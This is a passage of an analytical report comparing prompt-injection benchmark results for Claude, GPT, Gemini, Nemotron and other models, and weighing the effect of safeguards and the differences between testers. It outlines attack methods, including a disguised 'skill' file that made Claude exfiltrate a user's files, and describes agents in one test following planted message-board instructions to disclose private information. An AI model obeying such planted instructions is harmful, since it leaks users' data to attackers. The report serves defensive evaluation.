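| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Graphical interface | 200 | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Anthropic | Coding | 1 | Off / on | 7.03% / 2.09% |
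| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Anthropic | Browser | 1 | Off / on | 31.5% / 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Anthropic | Browser | Not stated | Apparently on | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attacks | Mixed | 1 | Not stated | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attacks | Mixed | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attacks | Mixed | 15 | Not stated | 20.0% |
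| GPT-5.6 Sol | Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Indirect injection | 1 | Not stated | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Indirect injection | 1 | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Gray Swan, for OpenAI | Mixed | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Indirect injection | 1 | Not stated | 2.87% (second-hand) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Dec 2026 | Gray Swan | Not stated | 15 | Not stated | 2.3% |
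| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Dec 2026 | Gray Swan | Not stated | 15 | Not stated | 94.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Late 2026 | PromptArmor | Office work | 5 | Not stated | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 | PromptArmor | Office work | 5 | Not stated | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Late 2026 | PromptArmor | Office work | 5 | Not stated | 10.0% |

### What added safeguards contribute

Safeguards made the biggest difference in Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.8. Professional attackers planted instructions in 129 web environments and made ten attempts in each. Safeguards cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.5%, a reduction of about 98%. In coding, they cut the success rate for a single attempt from 7.03% to 2.09%, a reduction of about 70%.

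Opus 4.6's results look much weaker when it operates a computer through a graphical interface, looking at the screen, clicking and typing. VentureBeat reports that attackers with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the safeguards probably protected three more scenarios in a very small test of 14.

Part of the contrast comes from the number of attempts. Suppose safeguards cut the chance of success from 5% to 0.5% per attempt in every scenario. An attacker with one attempt would succeed a tenth as often. With 200 independent attempts, the attacker would still succeed in 63% of scenarios, down from nearly 100%. The safeguards for Opus 4.6 could therefore have stopped most individual attacks and still failed against a persistent attacker.

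The same attacks never worked on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. VentureBeat attributes the difference to how narrow the setting is. A coding agent mostly reads files and program output, which the surrounding software can mark as outside content. An agent that works from the screen has to act on labels, buttons and messages that other people wrote, and a planted instruction can look like any of these. Some planted text also reaches the model in images, which a text filter cannot check.

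However, the later Opus 4.8 failed on 7.03% of single attempts in coding, whereas attackers had failed against Opus 4.6 even with 200 attempts. Some of this may be a real decline, since Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 did worse in coding than Opus 4.7. Stronger attacks probably explain much of the rest. The failure rate without safeguards also rose in browser tests, from 8.0% of attacks for Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's earlier test to 31.5% for the newer Opus 4.8 in the later one. Within that later test, newer models did better. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 50.7% of attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model not yet on sale, failed on 5.9%.

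Extended thinking did not help Opus 4.8 resist hidden instructions in the browser. With safeguards on, all of the roughly six successful attacks occurred with thinking switched on. These are too few to establish that thinking makes the model more vulnerable, especially if several came from the same web page.

Meta's LlamaFirewall combines the detector PromptGuard 2 with an auditor called AlignmentCheck. Meta reports, according to VentureBeat, that the pair cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo's 97 tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%. In Shire and Kim's test, PromptGuard 2 caught only 37% of injections, so the combined result is weak evidence of how well the detector works alone. AgentDojo is also public, so developers can tune a defence to it.

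Anthropic's 0.5% figure applies to its own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, which include these safeguards. A company that connects to Opus 4.8 through the API gets the model without them and has to add its own.

### Claude Opus 5 and its successors

Anthropic says that in its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 at resisting prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder presents Opus 5's perfect score in the browser test as a result for Anthropic's own software, which suggests the safeguards were on.

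The test with Gray Swan's attacks allows a comparison with other companies' models. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that one of Gray Swan's public contests drew 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. The benchmark that Anthropic used has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing because Claude models had scored nearly perfectly on an older benchmark.

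Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.1% of single attempts, so one attempt against it was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5.

With only 28 scenarios, small differences between the best scores mean little. If each scenario counts equally, a model would score 2.0% if attackers broke one scenario slightly more than half the time and never broke the other 27. Mythos 5's score is hardly different, since it is equivalent to attackers breaking that one scenario about three quarters of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% is equivalent to attackers always breaking between five and six scenarios, which is a much more convincing gap.

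Testers have reported less on Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September 2026. iAfrica gives the model's score for cheating on tests but not for injection, saying only that Anthropic's models came close behind the leaders. PromptArmor did not include Opus 5.5 in FrontierBreach, but it did include Claude Fable 5.2, which is also newer than Opus 5. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 each failed in 10.0% of cases.

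### OpenAI's models

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also trains them against. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, the largest of which is Sol. OpenAI added the injection results to the card on 3 August. One technique that imitates the model's own reasoning had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but TechRepublic reports that it worked on Sol less than 10% of the time.

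The three models rank in opposite orders on OpenAI's attacks and on Gray Swan's:

| Model | OpenAI's indirect attacks, per attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Sol did worst in the first test and best in the second, so a buyer choosing between Sol and Luna could decide differently depending on the test. The different number of attempts could explain the higher rates in the second column, but it does not easily explain this reversal. GPT-Red may have found attacks that worked especially well on Sol, or the smaller models may have failed to complete some of the actions the attacks called for.

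GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, failed on 0.01% of OpenAI's direct attacks and 0.21% of its indirect ones, about one eighteenth of Sol's indirect rate. The improvement was smaller on Gray Swan's attacks, where the failure rate within 15 attempts fell by about two thirds, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks are the better test because OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red.

Astra's 8.5% failure rate and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different collections of Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI's card uses 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026, and Anthropic's test uses 1,130. The larger collection is probably harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 27.0% of cases on it and 20.0% on the smaller one. Opus 5 still seems to resist Gray Swan's attacks better than Astra does. Sol's failure rate was about a third higher on the larger collection, but Opus 5's would have to quadruple to match Astra's.

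The figures are less certain for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released after Astra. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. The indirect figure, like the 95.80% given for GPT-6 Luna, comes from a blog's reading of the system card. If both figures are right, Sol's failure rate fell from 3.77% to 2.87% between generations, while Luna's rose from 2.94% to 4.20%. However, OpenAI describes both new models as substantially better than their predecessors. Either the attacks changed between the two tests or the blog misread a chart.

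Another OpenAI test supports the same ranking of the larger models. An agent with a browsing task finds a message board where other agents appear to have left instructions, for example to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such an instruction in 52% of the runs where it found the board, GPT-6 Sol in 11%, and Astra in none. OpenAI revised the scenario repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often it happens in practice.

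OpenAI has also replaced its older injection tests because recent models had "saturated" them. One covered connectors (links to services such as email), and another covered calls to search and other functions. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on connectors but 0.910 on function calls. That 9% failure rate left plenty of room for improvement, though Astra may have done better.

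### A simulated inbox with thousands of attacks

In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that run on Astra continuously and handle a user's email, calendar and other accounts. Such agents read far more outside text than chatbots do, so OpenAI tested repeated exposure. In each of 100 simulations, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 that GPT-Red wrote to make the dot leak information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red kept revising one email based on how the dot responded, but all 2,638 attempts failed.

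Counting each simulation once, the first result gives an upper bound of about 3% for the share of inboxes in which at least one attack works. Treating every email as an independent trial would put the success rate below about 0.02%, but emails within one simulation share the same user, tools and attacker. The attacker had useful information, including the policy on when a dot must ask for confirmation.

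Human testers found weaknesses that the automated attacks missed. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies in response and retested some of the scenarios. It says the remaining attacks are often hard to reproduce and usually need a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several apps. OpenAI gives no success rate for the human attacks, so the two zero rates are only for GPT-Red's attacks.

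### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 to collect results from one independent tester. Its injection score is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks compromises the model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%.

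Outside figures are especially useful for Google's models. VentureBeat found that Google's Gemini 3 documents claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no rate. Google published a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi calls the model's resistance "world class" but complains that he could not tell what many of the report's scores meant.

Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that this matters because a company that hosts such a model itself depends on the resistance the developer trained into it, since nobody else adds a classifier in front. Nemotron's score therefore applies to products that rely on the model alone, but may not apply to those that add good safeguards.

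Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. It also has business ties to the companies it ranks. It tests models for OpenAI's system cards and developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia. Nvidia ranks last on injection, so that result shows no sign of favouritism towards it.

### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor sells risk assessments of AI products, so it benefits when attacks look effective. It advertises FrontierBreach as the benchmark with the highest success rates against every leading developer's models and the only one known to break Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% figure contradicts the second claim, unless PromptArmor made it before the tracker appeared.

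The benchmark starts from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. A program then adds attacks modelled on ones that PromptArmor has found in real products. An attack might aim to steal data or install ransomware, and its success is determined by fixed rules rather than by a language model. PromptArmor's earlier attack on Claude Cowork, described by VentureBeat, illustrates the approach. A file disguised as a harmless "skill" document contained a hidden instruction that made Claude send a user's confidential files to the attacker. Claude sent them through Anthropic's own interface, which the product's network restrictions allowed. The attack worked on Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5.

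Gemini 4 Carbon again ranked near the top, with attacks succeeding in 2.4% of cases, followed by Argon at 4.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%. Across the 21 models in the original release, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. Grok 4.5 was the weakest at 91.4%, while its successor, Grok 4.7, failed in 33.3%. But Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, failing in 50.0% of cases compared with 31.4%, a difference larger than the margins of error.

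Every rate in the ranking corresponds to a whole number out of 210. PromptArmor's note "k=5" could mean that it ran 42 scenarios five times each, or that an attacker had five attempts in each of 210 scenarios. Under the first reading, the rate at which attacks succeed within five attempts would be higher than the published rate, and the margins of error would probably be too narrow, because repeated runs of one scenario tend to have similar results.

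### Why the rankings differ

Some disagreements between the rankings are small enough to be due to chance. Argon ranks above Carbon in the tracker but below it in FrontierBreach, where nine attacks succeeded against Argon and five against Carbon. Astra's apparent lead over Opus 5 in FrontierBreach is also small, with 16 successful attacks against Astra and 21 against Opus 5.

Chance does not fully explain the differences between Gray Swan's and PromptArmor's results. Opus 5 failed in 2.0% of cases on Gray Swan's attacks and 10.0% on PromptArmor's, although PromptArmor allowed fewer attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed less often on PromptArmor's attacks, at 50.0% compared with 64.7% on Gray Swan's. If PromptArmor's test were simply harder, both models should have done worse on it.

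The most likely reason the two rankings differ is that they use different attacks. Gray Swan collects attacks from contestants, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper by Dziemian and colleagues on its contest. These developers have had a better chance than Moonshot to study such attacks and train against them. Any such training would help less against PromptArmor's attacks. The tasks also differ. An agent reads more documents during a long office task, and an instruction that fits the task is harder to recognise. PromptArmor also ran every model at medium reasoning effort. Neither ranking's published scores separate a model's own resistance from the effect of added safeguards.

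Both testers nevertheless place the Gemini 4 models first and Kimi K3.1 Pro far behind them. This agreement is stronger evidence than the exact percentages, because the testers used different attacks and tasks. A company would learn more about the models in between from a test that resembles its own use.

### No separate results for hidden text

None of these scores separates attacks in invisible or encoded text from attacks in plain words. Anthropic divides its results for Opus 4.8 by setting (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing) and adds a live contest with rewards for successful attacks. Its card for Opus 4.6 uses the same four settings. OpenAI separates direct from indirect injection. PromptArmor analyses its results by industry, attacker's objective and the attack's entry point, but its ranking has only one figure per model.

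"Hidden" can mean different things in these reports. iAfrica describes prompt injection as attackers hiding instructions in content that an AI processes. By that definition, every indirect injection is hidden, even one in large black type. Participants in Gray Swan's contest had to hijack an agent without its user noticing, which depends on what the agent does and reports afterwards. Kolter says attackers increasingly use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. These passages may be fully visible.

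OpenAI's account of its human testing of dots comes closest to a result on hidden text. The testers found the agents resistant to attachments and to "injected or hidden instructions". OpenAI does not say how the instructions were hidden, how many the testers tried or how often those attempts failed.

An overall score limits the rate for hidden text only if the test contained enough of it. If R is the overall attack success rate and s is the share of attacks that used hidden text, the success rate of those attacks can be at most

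R / s.

Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single attempts, but no tester in the table publishes the share of attacks that used hidden text. If that share was 10%, and all attacks counted equally, at most 2% of the hidden-text attacks could have succeeded. The limit would be 20% if the share was 1%, and if it was 0.1%, all of them could have succeeded.

Instructions hidden in Unicode Tags may make up a very small share of the 1,130 attacks in Anthropic's test. TechFeed describes those attacks as ones that work broadly, and Unicode Tags instructions do not. They had almost no effect on GPT-5.2 in Graves's experiment and none on GPT-5.6 Sol in the test by Aiersilan and colleagues, possibly because OpenAI removes the characters. A collection that favours attacks effective on several models would tend to leave such instructions out, even if they work well on one company's products.

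The gains from safeguards have the same gap. The fall from 31.5% to 0.5% in Anthropic's browser test is an average over whatever the attackers wrote. If they used plain sentences, it shows only that the safeguards recognise plain sentences. The scores cover injection in general, so they don show whether safeguards handle hidden text better or worse than plain text. Claude Opus 5 pointed out the invisible characters in the teachers' assignment and did not follow the instructions in them, but the table has no separate figure for that kind of response.
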